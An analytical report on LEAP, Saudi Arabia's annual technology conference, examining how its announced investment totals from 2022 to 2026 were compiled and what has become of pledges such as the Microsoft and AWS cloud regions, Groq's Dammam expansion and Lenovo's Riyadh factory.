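# LEAP, the Saudi technology conference, and its AI investment announcements, 2022–2026

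## What LEAP is, who runs it and how its investment totals are counted

LEAP is an annual technology conference and trade fair in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. It began in February 2022, and its fifth edition ran from 31 August to 3 September 2026. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) organises it with two partners: Tahaluf, an events company majority-owned by the British group Informa, and the Saudi Federation for Cybersecurity, Programming and Drones (SAFCSP). The government presents the event as part of Vision 2030, its programme to make the economy less dependent on oil.

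On the first day of each edition, the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, announces a total for new technology investment. The figure was $6.4 billion in 2022 and $14.9 billion in 2025. *From Riyadh to the World* (2026), a review MCIT published two days before the fifth edition, puts the total for the first four editions at more than $44.2 billion. These totals cover investments that companies and state bodies announced at LEAP, and the review doesn't report how much money they have since spent or how many projects they have finished.

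LEAP is a large trade fair with a conference attached. Technology companies come to sell, start-ups to find investors, and governments and companies to announce agreements. In 2025 it ran for four days at the exhibition centre in Malham, with more than 1,000 speakers on 15 stages, according to TahawulTech's *LEAP 2025 Opens with Announcement of Record-breaking US$14.9 Billion Investment* (2025). Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, discussed quantum computing with the minister on the main stage. Elsewhere, visitors could watch a professional boxer try a virtual reality boxing game or see a dress from Adobe whose fabric changes its pattern. In July 2026 the organisers held the first foreign edition, LEAP East in Hong Kong, which drew more than 25,000 visitors by MCIT's count.

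### The organisers

MCIT supplies the minister, the opening speech and the official totals. SAFCSP, a state-backed federation, co-organises LEAP and owns part of Tahaluf. Tahaluf, the professional events company of the three, says it had more than 300 staff in 2025. LEAP is only one of its shows. Informa's *Annual Report 2025 Strategic Report* describes a portfolio of around 20 brands, including a Riyadh edition of the payments conference Money20/20.

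MCIT has described Tahaluf's ownership in two ways. *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Its Position as a Regional and Global Hub* (MCIT, February 2025) described the company as a joint venture of SAFCSP and Informa, "supported by the Events Investment Fund", which is part of the National Development Fund, a state body. Eighteen months later, *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Leads AI Era* (MCIT, 2026) listed the Events Investment Fund as a third partner.

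Only the description of Tahaluf's ownership changed. Informa's *Saudi Arabia's EIF acquires stake in Tahaluf* (2023) shows that the Events Investment Fund (EIF) bought its stake in July 2023, and Tahaluf's chief executive, Mike Champion, referred to three shareholders at the time. Clyde & Co (2024), the law firm that advised Informa on the sale, named the buyers as the fund and Union Company For Exhibitions and Conferences, which SAFCSP owns. Fortune (2024) also named both Saudi partners, two months before MCIT described the joint venture without mentioning the fund. The Saudi-owned event producer Sela said in 2023 that it intended to become a fourth investor, but Tahaluf lists only the three.

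Informa, the British partner, owned 51% of Tahaluf Events Limited at the end of 2025 and other shareholders owned 49%, the same split as a year earlier, according to Informa's *Annual Report 2025 Financial Statements*. The report does not divide the 49% between the two Saudi holders. It lists Tahaluf as a subsidiary, which means Informa controls the company in accounting terms, although everyone involved calls it a joint venture.

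Revenue is harder to establish because Tahaluf is not one of Informa's five divisions. Informa's *2025 Capital Markets Day* (2025) puts the group's 2024 revenue from the Gulf states at over $500 million. In a company statement published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *Tahaluf's B2B Live Events overtake $17bn economic impact*, Champion forecast that Tahaluf would grow by more than 30% in 2025, taking annual revenue "well beyond $200m". This is a chief executive's forecast, not an audited result, and neither figure separates out LEAP's revenue.

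The same organisers are the source of the attendance figures. MCIT gives the following numbers, most of them as minimums ("more than").

| Edition | Visitors | Speakers | Exhibitors | Start-ups | Investors attending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 100,000 | 500 | 700 | 403 | 330 |
| 2023 | 172,000 | 700 | 900 | 500 | 1,026 |
| 2024 | 215,000 | 1,100 | 1,800 | 600 | 1,600 |
| 2025 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 680 | not given |

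MCIT does not name an auditor for these figures. It also does not define "visitor", so a person who came on all four days might be counted once or four times. Informa gave the same figure of 172,000 for 2023, but it is not an independent source because it is the majority owner of the company that runs the event. MCIT describes the series as "sustained growth", which is accurate through 2024. In 2025, the numbers of visitors and speakers fell slightly and the number of exhibitors did not change, while the value of the announcements continued to rise.

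### What the totals contain

In these totals, a pledge is any sum or project announced at LEAP. The firmest kind is a signed contract with a supplier, a buyer and a price. A company's plan for its own spending is weaker, because the company can enlarge, delay or abandon it without breaking an agreement. A memorandum of understanding is weaker still, because it is a statement of intent that usually binds neither party to spend money.

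Some pledges have no stated dollar value. In 2025 the investment firm KKR and its partner Gulf Data Hub announced data centres with a capacity of up to 300 megawatts (MW), the unit of electrical power used to measure data centre size, and Alibaba Cloud announced a training programme. MCIT listed both alongside investments with dollar values and did not say what value, if any, it gave them in the total.

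By the time anyone goes back to check, a pledge will have one of five delivery statuses:

- Operating: customers are using the service, or the fund or factory is doing the work its sponsor described.
- Under construction: there is evidence of building work or of spending, but nobody can use the result yet.
- Promised for a date: the sponsor stands by the pledge and has named a date, without visible work so far.
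- No public trace: nothing published since the announcement shows either progress or cancellation.
- Dropped: the sponsor has cancelled the project or withdrawn from it.

A project labeled "no public trace" may still have gone ahead, since a private company can spend a great deal without publishing anything about it. A project labeled "operating" may not have received all the money promised. For example, a company that promised $1 billion over ten years may start its service after spending $100 million.

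The edition totals in MCIT's review are $6.4 billion for 2022, $9.5 billion for 2023, $13.4 billion for 2024 and $14.9 billion for 2025, which add up to $44.2 billion. The more than $15 billion that MCIT announced in 2026 would take the sum past $59 billion.

In February 2025, though, the organisers gave a lower total for the same four editions, more than $42.4 billion, according to TahawulTech's report on the opening of that year's event. The $1.8 billion gap must come from 2023 and 2024, because the first-day total and MCIT's later edition total are the same in both 2022 and 2025. The organisers' figure leaves $21.1 billion for 2023 and 2024, where MCIT now counts $22.9 billion. The likeliest explanation is that the organisers were adding up first-day totals in 2025, since the four of them come close to $42.4 billion, and that MCIT's review also includes what companies announced on the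 later days of the 2023 and 2024 editions.

If so, MCIT's series is not quite consistent. The totals for 2023 and 2024 would cover whole editions, while those for 2022 and 2025 would cover only the first day, unless no further sums were announced after the first day in those years. The rise from $13.4 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2025 would then understate the growth in announcements. The differences are small relative to the totals, but a comparison between editions needs the first-day figure for each.

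Sources also describe the totals differently. TahawulTech called the $42.4 billion "technology-related infrastructure investments". MCIT's phrase, "launches and investments", is more accurate, because a good part of the 2022 money was not for infrastructure.

### The 2022 edition

The first total is the easiest to break down. On the opening day, the Saudi financial news site Argaam published a list, *Investments worth $6.4 bln unveiled during Leap 22 tech event* (2022), in which the items with stated values add up exactly to the minister's figure.

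| Who announced it | Sum | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aramco, the state-controlled oil company | $1 billion | Prosperity7, a venture capital fund for start-ups |
| stc, the telecoms group controlled by the Public Investment Fund | $1 billion | MENA Hub, a regional centre for cloud and digital services |
| NEOM, the new city project of the Public Investment Fund | $1 billion | A programme including XVRS, a virtual reality platform, and M3LD, a system for managing personal data |
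| J&T Express, eWTP Arabia and partners | up to $2 billion | A logistics hub, over ten years |
| Others | $1.4 billion | Start-ups, venture capital and digital content |

The Public Investment Fund is Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, so the first three rows are all state-linked money. They add up to $3 billion, or 47% of the total.

Most of the last row is probably state-linked money too. Middle East AI News' *Saudi commits $6.4b to future tech* (2022) mentions Ignite, a $1.1 billion Saudi programme for entertainment and digital media, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Announces $6.4 Billion Investments in Future Tech* (2022) mentions more than $300 million for start-up funds and similar ventures. Together these come to $1.4 billion and match Argaam's description of the row. However, Asharq Al-Awsat attributes the $1.4 billion to King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, a state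 research body, so the accounts differ on who was paying. If the row does include Ignite, state-linked money was at least $4.1 billion, or 64% of the total.

That leaves J&T Express, a logistics company founded in Indonesia, as the only foreign company on Argaam's list with a sum beside its name. Asharq Al-Awsat also reported a $2 billion joint venture between the Public Investment Fund and a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Counting it separately would bring the total to $8.4 billion, not $6.4 billion. Either the organisers left it out or it is a second description of the J&T deal, in which case the sovereign fund provided part of that money too. MCIT now cites the $6.4 billion as an early sign that LEAP could "attract global capital", but on these lists at most a third of it was foreign, and probably less.

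Middle East AI News raised a different objection in the week of the event. It wrote that the total combined broad estimates for new investments with others that their sponsors had already announced, and seemed a little arbitrary as a statistic. It did not say which items were old. It then asked whether this mattered, given that Saudi Arabia was investing billions in technology anyway. That is a reasonable response if the question is whether the Saudi state is serious about the sector. But it doesn't show what LEAP added, since a project that was going ahead anyway would raise the total without raising investment. Including old announcements also makes year-on-year growth hard to interpret, because their share of the total could differ between editions.

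The $6.4 billion total also doesn't show how much spending to expect in a given year, such as 2023. The J&T figure is a maximum ("up to") for spending over a decade, the venture fund has no stated term, and the two named products were only part of the NEOM programme.

The same vagueness makes the pledges hard to follow up. Investments by Prosperity7 would show that the fund was operating, but only its accounts could show whether Aramco had put in the full billion. Aramco also meant the fund to back entrepreneurs across the globe, so the fund could spend all its money without investing any in Saudi Arabia. The stc pledge is hard to separate from the group's other spending, because a telecoms group builds data centres and lays cables as part of its normal business. A new building would show that the hub existed, but not which spending belonged to the pledge. In the same week, according to Middle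 East AI News, stc was planning to move its data centre and cable business into a new company valued at about $560 million. Such a transfer rearranges assets the group already owns, so any count of what stc delivered would have to keep it separate from new investment.

J&T's pledge does specify a period, but it is ten years, ending in about 2032. The partners could have spent very little by December 2026 and still be within its terms.

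MCIT did not fill these gaps in its August 2026 review. It repeated the $6.4 billion figure and gave the number of start-ups and investors who had attended, but it did not name any project from 2022 or say how much had been spent on one. The opening-day lists and the review are therefore not enough to establish the delivery status of Prosperity7, the MENA Hub or the J&T logistics hub.

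## 2023 and 2024: cloud companies pledge data centres

Saudi state-linked groups probably supplied most of the money at the first LEAP. In 2023 the two largest named pledges came from American companies, Microsoft and Oracle. Both were for cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that serve customers in one area. In 2024 Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a larger pledge than either.

These companies had commercial reasons to build in Saudi Arabia. Some customers want to keep their data inside the country, and a cloud company without a local region can't offer them that. *Amazon Web Services among firms investing over $10 billion* (Martin, 2024) reported that the government had also set a deadline for foreign firms to establish regional headquarters in the country or risk losing government contracts, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft did so in 2023. Neither reason depends on LEAP,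 so it is hard to say how much of the investment would have gone ahead without the conference.

### The 2023 total

On 6 February 2023, the minister announced more than $9 billion in investments. MCIT's *LEAP 23 Announces Investments worth over $9 Billion* (2023) breaks down the figure.

| Who announced it | Sum | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | $2.1 billion | A "hyperscale" (very large) cloud |
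| Oracle | $1.5 billion | New cloud regions |
| Aramco and Zoom | $434 million | A cloud region for Zoom, the video-call company |
| Huawei | $400 million | A cloud region |
| Others, not named | $4.5 billion | "Multiple sectors" |

The items add up to $8.93 billion, slightly less than the announced figure, so MCIT either rounded something down or left something out. The $434 million for Zoom is also slightly uncertain, because MCIT's English text gives the amount in a separate sentence after mentioning Zoom, and Gulf News (2023) listed the Zoom project without a price.

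Microsoft, Oracle and Huawei account for $4 billion, or about 45% of the itemised money in 2023. The foreign share in 2022 was at most a third. The 2023 foreign share could be higher than 45%, because the last row is $4.5 billion of mixed "global and local investments". MCIT did not split that sum or name any of the investors, so half of the 2023 money cannot be followed up. Gulf News reported that the $4.5 billion "has been invested", although the minister had only just announced it.

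MCIT now puts the total for the whole 2023 edition at $9.5 billion. Subtracting the other first-day totals from the organisers' cumulative $42.4 billion leaves about $9.2 billion for the first day of 2023, which suggests the later days added roughly $300 million.

### The 2024 total

The first-day total in March 2024 was $11.9 billion, almost all of it from two companies. The sums below come from Asharq Al-Awsat's *LEAP 24 Investments in New Technologies, Cloud Computing, Data Centers* (2024), except for the last row, which is the remainder.

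| Who announced it | Sum | Share | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | $5.3 billion | 45% | A cloud region |
| DataVolt | $5 billion | 42% | Data centres of more than 300 MW |
| ServiceNow, a business software company | $500 million | 4% | Regional services and training |
| IBM | $250 million | 2% | A software development centre |
| Others | about $850 million | 7% | Not itemised |

Asharq Al-Awsat also listed several projects without giving their cost. Dell planned a manufacturing and fulfilment centre, Aramco planned an innovation laboratory, and the software companies Datadog and UiPath each planned a training academy. These projects may account for some of the remaining $850 million.

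AWS, ServiceNow and IBM together pledged $6.05 billion, about 51% of the first-day total in 2024. The foreign share was smaller than the AWS headline suggested because DataVolt is a Saudi company. The purpose of the money changed more than its source. Data centres took 87% of the first-day total in 2024, against about half of the itemised money in 2023. The total had also come to depend heavily on single pledges. If either AWS or DataVolt had waited a year, the 2024 figure would have been below that of 2023.

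The later days brought in a different kind of money. At the closing ceremony Faisal Al Khamisi, the chairman of SAFCSP, said that companies and funds had announced more than $1.5 billion after the first day, which raised the edition total to $13.4 billion. ABC Saudi Arabia's *LEAP 24 sets new records; draws $13.4bn in investments* (2024) reported his speech and described several deals:

- seven announcements of investment funds and start-up financing rounds, worth more than $888 million
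- two funds for gaming and e-sports, worth $120 million together, with the state's Social Development Bank among the backers
- a $100 million fund from the investment firm Oasis for early-stage companies
- a $50 million fund for technology start-ups in Saudi Arabia and the wider region

It isn't clear whether the $888 million includes some of the other funds. If they are all separate, the list comes to about $1.16 billion, which still leaves some $340 million unexplained. Either way, most of the identifiable money was for venture capital, as was much of the 2022 total. The move towards data centres shows up mainly in the first-day figures.

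This $1.5 billion and the roughly $300 million from the later days of 2023 would together account for the $1.8 billion gap between MCIT's edition totals and the organisers' cumulative figure.

At the same ceremony, Tahaluf's chief executive, Mike Champion, said that the investments had grown from $6 billion to $12 billion through "binding agreements". In the press release that accompanied the largest pledge, *AWS to Launch an Infrastructure Region in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, Amazon said more cautiously that AWS "is planning to invest" more than $5.3 billion. The release does not describe a contract obliging AWS to spend the full amount.

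### Oracle and Huawei

Oracle's pledge has the clearest result. The company opened a cloud region in Jeddah in 2020, three years before the pledge, and now has another in Riyadh. Both were operating in late November 2026, according to *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), an Arabic-language survey of Saudi cloud regions by ifynx, a software company that builds applications for clients in the Gulf. The survey does not give an opening date for the Riyadh region.

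Oracle's pledge is therefore listed as operating, though it may have been only partly delivered. MCIT's 2023 announcement referred to new cloud regions, in the plural. Riyadh is one, but Jeddah can't count as another because it was already open.

Huawei's status is harder to determine from the same evidence. MCIT gave no opening date for the $400 million region, and the ifynx survey covers only Microsoft, AWS, Google and Oracle, so Huawei's absence from it doesn't justify labelling the pledge "no public trace". MCIT also announced the "launch" of Zoom's region without saying whether customers could already use it.

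It is harder to verify whether IBM's software centre and ServiceNow's regional services have been delivered than whether a cloud region has opened. A cloud region has a name, a location and an entry on a public list, and customers can tell whether it works, while a company can localise its services gradually through hiring and training, with no clear opening date.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's Saudi Arabia East region has taken much longer to reach customers than to build. Microsoft didn't mention the $2.1 billion pledge in either of its 2026 announcements about the region, but MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft to Launch Saudi Arabia East Cloud Region in November 2026* traces the project to LEAP in February 2023.

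- February 2023: The minister announced Microsoft's $2.1 billion investment. MCIT's account gave no opening date.
- December 2024: Microsoft (2024) reported that construction was complete on three sites and that it expected the region to be available in 2026.
- February 2026: Microsoft (2026) confirmed that customers would be able to run workloads there "from Q4 2026", meaning October to December.
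- 31 August 2026: On the first day of LEAP, Microsoft (2026) narrowed the date to November.
- 28 November 2026: ifynx checked Microsoft's public list of regions and found Saudi Arabia East still marked "coming soon".

The region is in the Eastern Province and has three availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, so that a failure in one zone need not affect the others. Three sites were completed in 2024, which fits this design and is good evidence that Microsoft had spent a substantial amount by then. Their completion does not explain why customers were still waiting almost two years later, but a finished building needs servers and network equipment before anyone can use it, and regulators may also need to approve the service. In its February 2026 statement, Microsoft mentioned visits to the site by government and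 regulatory delegations, so approvals may have been part of the remaining work.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Azure regions list* (Azure is its cloud service) did not include Saudi Arabia East, even as a future region. Microsoft had added it by 22 November, the update date on the version that ifynx checked. That version gave the location as Dammam but did not mark the region as open.

ifynx was careful about what to infer from this. It noted that cloud companies often update their documentation on the day a region opens, so a "coming soon" label with three days of the month left was not proof of a delay. It also cited a moderator on Microsoft's question forum, who wrote in August that the fourth quarter was a target and not a confirmed date for general availability. That was a weaker commitment than the one in Microsoft's press release at the end of the same month.

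Based on the latest check, on 28 November, the region's delivery status is under construction. Unless Microsoft opened the region in the last three days of November, it missed the date it gave at LEAP, but it can still meet the February promise by opening the region before the end of December.

### AWS

In March 2024 AWS promised to launch a region with three availability zones in 2026, and it has kept to that year. Amazon said in 2025 that it "is currently building" the region, and announced at LEAP on 31 August 2026 that the region was on track to launch in December. If customers can use it by the end of December, AWS will have met its original date, 33 months after the pledge.

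There is no sign that the AWS region in Saudi Arabia has opened. In August, AWS's global infrastructure page listed 39 regions in service, with Saudi Arabia and Chile planned, and Amazon expects the Saudi region to be the 40th. The ifynx survey still listed it as due in December. AWS held re:Invent, its largest annual conference, in the first days of December, and as of the 2nd, the headlines in Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) covered new chips, models and software but no Saudi opening. This is weak evidence, since a regional launch might not make a list of the main announcements. The region's delivery status is under construction, with an opening due this month.

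Madhavi Reddy, who manages AWS in the Middle East, North Africa and Turkey, spoke to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah during LEAP. In September 2026, the newspaper's *أمازون ويب" تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية .. ومنطقة سحابية في ديسمبر* (2026) reported that the $5.3 billion region was part of more than $10.3 billion in AWS capital investments in the kingdom.

The extra $5 billion almost certainly comes from a separate project, an "AI Zone" in Riyadh that the same article describes. AWS is developing the zone, a site for training and running AI models, with HUMAIN, the AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund. The article puts the investment in the zone at more than $5 billion. Adding that to the $5.3 billion for the region gives $10.3 billion. Amazon had announced the zone in 2025 as an investment on top of the region, so the two figures do not overlap.

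It may credit AWS with too much, however. Amazon's 2025 announcement stated that AWS and HUMAIN together planned to invest the $5 billion-plus, without giving each partner's share. If HUMAIN pays for part of the zone, some of the $10.3 billion is Saudi state money and not foreign investment. Nor does the higher figure mean that the cost of the cloud region has doubled, or that AWS has already spent the money. (AWS and DataVolt also pledged $10.3 billion between them in 2024, but that is a coincidence.)

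### An open region and a spent sum

An open cloud region proves that a facility exists and that customers can buy services from it, but not that the company spent the sum it announced. A company can open with a modest number of servers and add more as demand grows, so spending may continue for years, or stop early if customers don't come. Oracle's Riyadh region would look much the same to a customer whether Oracle had spent $500 million or $1.5 billion on it.

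Checking the sum would require a figure from Microsoft for its spending in Saudi Arabia, but its 2026 announcements contain no investment figures. The August announcement cites a Microsoft-sponsored study by the research firm IDC, which forecasts that the Saudi economy will gain $44 billion in revenue from 2027 to 2030 through Microsoft, its partners and its cloud users. IDC attributes about 13.4% of this, or $5.9 billion, to the new cloud region. These are revenue forecasts across many companies, so they can't be used to determine what Microsoft paid for its data centres.

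Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, reported that Microsoft planned to spend at least $10 billion by 2030. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the figure covers future spending in several countries, while the 2023 pledge concerned only one.

Amazon still gives a figure for its region, but it has changed how it describes the money. In 2024 the $5.3 billion plan included training for students and developers. In 2025 Amazon wrote that it "is investing" the money to develop the region. In August 2026, four months before the promised opening, it called the same amount "planned cloud infrastructure investment" and described its training programmes separately. Amazon did not say in any of these statements how much AWS had spent. The two innovation centres for start-ups that AWS promised in 2024 were also unfinished in August 2026, when Amazon wrote that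 it "is establishing" them.

MCIT published notices about both companies on 1 September 2026. *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) follows Amazon's statement almost word for word, including the "planned" $5.3 billion, and *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026) repeats Microsoft's date. The notices therefore don't independently confirm the spending.

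Neither Microsoft nor Amazon gave the capacity of its cloud region in its 2026 announcements, and capacity alone would not give a reliable estimate of the spending, because the cost per megawatt depends on what a sum includes. DataVolt's 2024 plan works out at no more than about $17 million per MW. The AI Zone, with more than $5 billion for a target of 50 MW by 2028, comes to at least $100 million per MW, about six times as much, presumably because that sum also has to pay for AI chips. Al-Eqtisadiah put the number of chips at up to 150,000.

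## 2025: $14.9 billion in AI announcements

On Sunday 9 February 2025, the minister announced $14.9 billion in what MCIT described as investments and projects in artificial intelligence. This was more than the 2024 first-day total, almost all of which came from AWS and DataVolt. The 2025 total is much harder to break down, because the ministry listed ten deals but gave amounts for only six.

| Who announced it | Sum | Purpose, according to MCIT |
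| --- | --- | --- |
| Alat, a manufacturing company owned by the Public Investment Fund, and Lenovo, the computer maker | $2 billion | A manufacturing and technology centre, and Lenovo's regional headquarters |
| Groq, an American AI chip company, and Aramco Digital | $1.5 billion | AI cloud computing |
| Salesforce, a business software company | $500 million | Expanding Hyperforce, its cloud platform |
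| Databricks, a data software company | $300 million | Tools for app developers |
| Tencent Cloud | $150 million | Its first cloud region in the Middle East |
| SambaNova, an American AI company | $140 million | AI infrastructure |
| Google, KKR with Gulf Data Hub, Qualcomm, Alibaba Cloud | not given | An AI hub, data centres, a language model and PC, training |

The six prices add up to $4.59 billion, or 31% of the total. That leaves $10.3 billion without a name beside it.

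Arab News' *Saudi Arabia announces $14.9bn investment deals in LEAP 2025* (2025) partly explains the total. After listing the named deals, which come to $4.59 billion, it mentions further infrastructure and AI investments and start-up funding rounds worth "over $10.9 billion". Together these make $15.49 billion, about $590 million more than the announced total, so the $10.9 billion must include some of the named deals. The figures match if it includes the three smaller deals, worth $590 million, but not Lenovo, Groq and Salesforce, worth $4 billion. This could be a coincidence, and neither MCIT nor Arab News gave a breakdown of the $10.9 billion.

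The four deals without a price might account for some of the missing money. The KKR and Gulf Data Hub data centres alone could easily cost several billion dollars. Qualcomm's product launch and Alibaba's training programme probably added little. Google's regional president, Tara Brady, said the company could contribute $70 billion to the economy over ten years. That is a forecast of economic effects and is more than four times the $14.9 billion total, so MCIT can't have counted it as investment.

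### The later days

Companies kept announcing deals after the opening. On the Monday they pledged more than $7.4 billion, according to Cabral (2025), in *Leap 2025*:

- DataVolt: $5 billion for a data centre campus at NEOM
- Alfanar Projects, a Saudi engineering firm: $1.4 billion for 88 MW of data centres at four locations
- Mobily, a Saudi telecoms company: $905 million for data centres and submarine cables
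- Zoom: $75 million, including a data centre in the kingdom
- Saudi Arabian Railways: $51 million for a fibre-optic network

Some of the announced work was already under way. Mobily was developing 39 MW of data centres and had already completed 13 MW. In 2023, MCIT had announced the "launch" of a cloud region for Zoom, but in 2025 Zoom was still promising to launch a dedicated Saudi data centre. This casts some doubt on the 2023 announcement, though the promised data centre may have been an additional one.

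Arab News' *Saudi Arabia unveils $1.78bn investments to advance AI, digital talent* (2025) reports a further $1.78 billion announced on Tuesday. The data centre company Equinix pledged $1 billion of it, starting with a 100 MW facility. Most of the rest was for venture funds, start-ups and gaming ($300 million). EDGNEX, a data centre developer, said it aimed to reach 500 MW in the kingdom by 2030 but did not give a cost.

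If the later days' announcements were on top of the $14.9 billion, the total for LEAP 2025 should be about $24 billion. On the Wednesday, Semafor's *Investors back Saudi AI ambitions, pledging $20B during tech conference* (2025) put the week's commitments above $20 billion. But Arab News' *LEAP 2025 concludes with multi-billion dollar investments and global expansion* (2025) gave the total as "exceeding $14.9 billion", and MCIT used the same figure in its 2026 review. The organisers had added $1.5 billion for the later days in 2024, so it would be strange for them to leave out $9 billion in 2025.

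The most likely explanation is that the minister's figure already covered the whole week. On the opening day he spoke of $14.9 billion "in this LEAP alone", which could refer to the full event. MEED's *Saudi Arabia attracts $14.9bn in tech investments* (2025), an itemised list in a Gulf business publication, includes DataVolt, Alfanar and Mobily in the $14.9 billion, along with Groq and Lenovo. The sums are also consistent with this reading, since MCIT's six priced deals, Monday's $7.4 billion and Tuesday's $1.78 billion add up to about $13.8 billion, leaving $1.1 billion for everything else. This reading would also explain why MCIT named a $140 million deal on Sunday but left out more than $10 billion of other deals, since the companies behind the larger ones had yet to present them.

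There is evidence that the $14.9 billion covered only the first day. MCIT attributed the full sum to that day, and Cabral wrote that Monday's announcements came after the $14.9 billion. MEED may have merged two days of news. But if the figure did cover the week, it should be compared with MCIT's $13.4 billion for the whole 2024 edition, which gives growth of about 11%. Comparing it with the 2024 first-day total of $11.9 billion would overstate growth at 25%.

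### Who pays whom

Adshead (2025), in *Saudi puts $15bn into AI as experts debate next steps*, described the total as planned investment by the kingdom. Semafor's headline instead referred to investors backing Saudi ambitions. The money for the two largest deals on MCIT's list came from Saudi Arabia.

Groq's *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025) announced that the company had "secured a $1.5 billion commitment from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia" to supply more of its AI systems. Groq also told Reuters that it would receive the funds during 2025 to expand its data centre in Dammam, according to The Star's *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025). Saudi Arabia was therefore the customer, although Arab News reported that Groq was investing the $1.5 billion in its project with Aramco, and Semafor also called it a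 commitment by Groq.

Lenovo set out the terms of its deal with Alat for shareholders nine months before LEAP, in *Strategic Collaboration with Alat and Proposed Issuance of Convertible Bonds* (2024). Alat agreed to buy $2 billion of three-year, interest-free convertible bonds. At the end of the three years, Alat can take its money back or exchange the bonds for shares, which would give it about 10.8% of Lenovo at the initial conversion price. Lenovo planned to use the proceeds, about $1.98 billion after costs, to repay debt and for general corporate purposes. Lenovo (2025) announced on 8 January that the sale was complete, a month before the minister included the $2 billion in his total.

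Under the 2024 agreement, Lenovo would also set up a regional headquarters and a factory in Saudi Arabia, and Alat would provide the factory premises. Alat could refuse to buy the bonds if the companies failed to agree on the detailed terms of the Saudi operations. So it is fair to say that Saudi Arabia used a large interest-free loan to attract a manufacturer. It is less accurate to call the $2 billion an investment "to establish" the centre, as MCIT did, because Lenovo had told its shareholders that it would spend the money on other things.

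Together the two deals account for $3.5 billion, or 76% of the total value of the deals on MCIT's list that have a stated price. Neither sum is foreign direct investment in Saudi Arabia, because in both deals a Saudi buyer or lender pays a foreign company. Lenovo's spending on the factory from its own funds could count, but MENA Startup Digest's *Lenovo Begins Saudi Production, Targets 2M Units Annually for Export* (2026) notes that nobody has disclosed that amount.

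MCIT and Arab News described the other four priced deals as foreign companies' plans for their own spending. These deals total $1.09 billion, about 7% of the $14.9 billion. If the $14.9 billion covers the whole week, adding the Equinix and Zoom deals would raise the share to about 15%. In 2024, AWS, ServiceNow and IBM alone accounted for half of the first-day total. The 2025 share would be higher if the Google, KKR and Gulf Data Hub deals had published values, but based on the values available, the foreign contribution fell sharply while the headline total reached a record.

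Some of this $1.09 billion is also only loosely tied to building anything in the kingdom. Databricks planned to spend its $300 million over five years, partly on training and expanding its own business. Arab News described Salesforce's $500 million as an investment "in the region", while MCIT presented it as a Saudi project that would serve regional customers. Tencent's $150 million covered partnerships and other resources as well as infrastructure.

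### Groq after the pledge

Groq makes chips called language processing units (LPUs) for inference, which means running AI models that have already been trained. The $1.5 billion was to expand its Dammam data centre, which predates the pledge. The Decoder's *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia* described an earlier agreement with Aramco to start with 19,000 LPUs and perhaps expand to 200,000. In December 2024 Groq filled several Boeing 747s with equipment for the site, according to Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025), and by February customers were using the centre through GroqCloud, its online service.

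Groq needed US export licences for the expansion because its chips are subject to export controls. It told Reuters in February 2025 that it had the licences to ship them to Dammam. In May, Groq announced that the Saudi company HUMAIN had named it an official inference provider.

By the summer, however, Groq had lowered its 2025 revenue forecast from $2 billion to $500 million, according to TrendForce's *Groq Cuts 2025 Revenue Projection by USD 1.5B* (2025). The article cited industry sources in Business Korea, who thought the Saudi deal had probably been delayed, and a report in The Information that Saudi Arabia had begun importing chips from Nvidia and AMD instead. If Groq was right about its licences, export controls are unlikely to have caused the delay. Competition from Nvidia and AMD is a more plausible cause, but the evidence for it is second-hand.

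Middle East AI News' *Groq seeks $500 million to fulfil Saudi orders*, again citing The Information, also reported that Groq wanted to raise $300 million to $500 million to fulfil its Saudi contracts. This suggests that the Saudi side hadn't paid for most of the order in advance. Groq expected about $500 million in revenue from its Saudi business in 2025, a third of the pledge. It later forecast the same amount for the whole company that year, so its Saudi revenue was probably lower.

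In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's chip technology and hired several of its leaders, including Jonathan Ross, the founder who had demonstrated the Dammam system at LEAP. SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026) valued the deal at $20 billion. Groq said that it would remain an independent company and that GroqCloud would continue without interruption. It is now mainly a cloud operator and uses Nvidia equipment based on Groq's earlier technology.

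The Dammam centre is probably still operating. eWeek's *Groq Raises $650M to Expand AI Inference Cloud After Nvidia Deal* reported that Groq had 13 data centres, including at least one in the Middle East. But the Dammam centre was open before LEAP 2025, so its continued operation doesn't show that the expansion was delivered. In August 2026 the 13 sites had a combined capacity of 57 MW, an average of about 4.4 MW each. That total doesn't show Dammam's share. None of these accounts gives the amount Saudi Arabia has paid, and none contains evidence that the expansion took place.

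### The Lenovo factory

Lenovo and Alat broke ground on the Lenovo factory near Riyadh's international airport, with production due to start in 2026 (Lenovo, 2025). At LEAP 2026, Lenovo showed the first laptop it had made in Saudi Arabia. Salman Faqeeh, who runs Lenovo's Saudi business, said then that large-scale production would begin late in the year (Hommadi, 2026). He called the factory Lenovo's largest outside China and its first anywhere to make laptops, desktops, servers and Motorola phones at one site.

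Tarek Al-Anqari, Lenovo's regional president, expected all four production lines to be in full operation in December and all four types of product to be on sale in Saudi Arabia by February 2027, MENA Startup Digest reported. More than 100 Saudi engineers and technicians were training at Lenovo's factories in China before joining the local teams. Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تستعد لبدء تصنيع وتصدير هواتف ذكية ديسمبر المقبل* (2026), published in mid-September, also gave December as the start date for phones.

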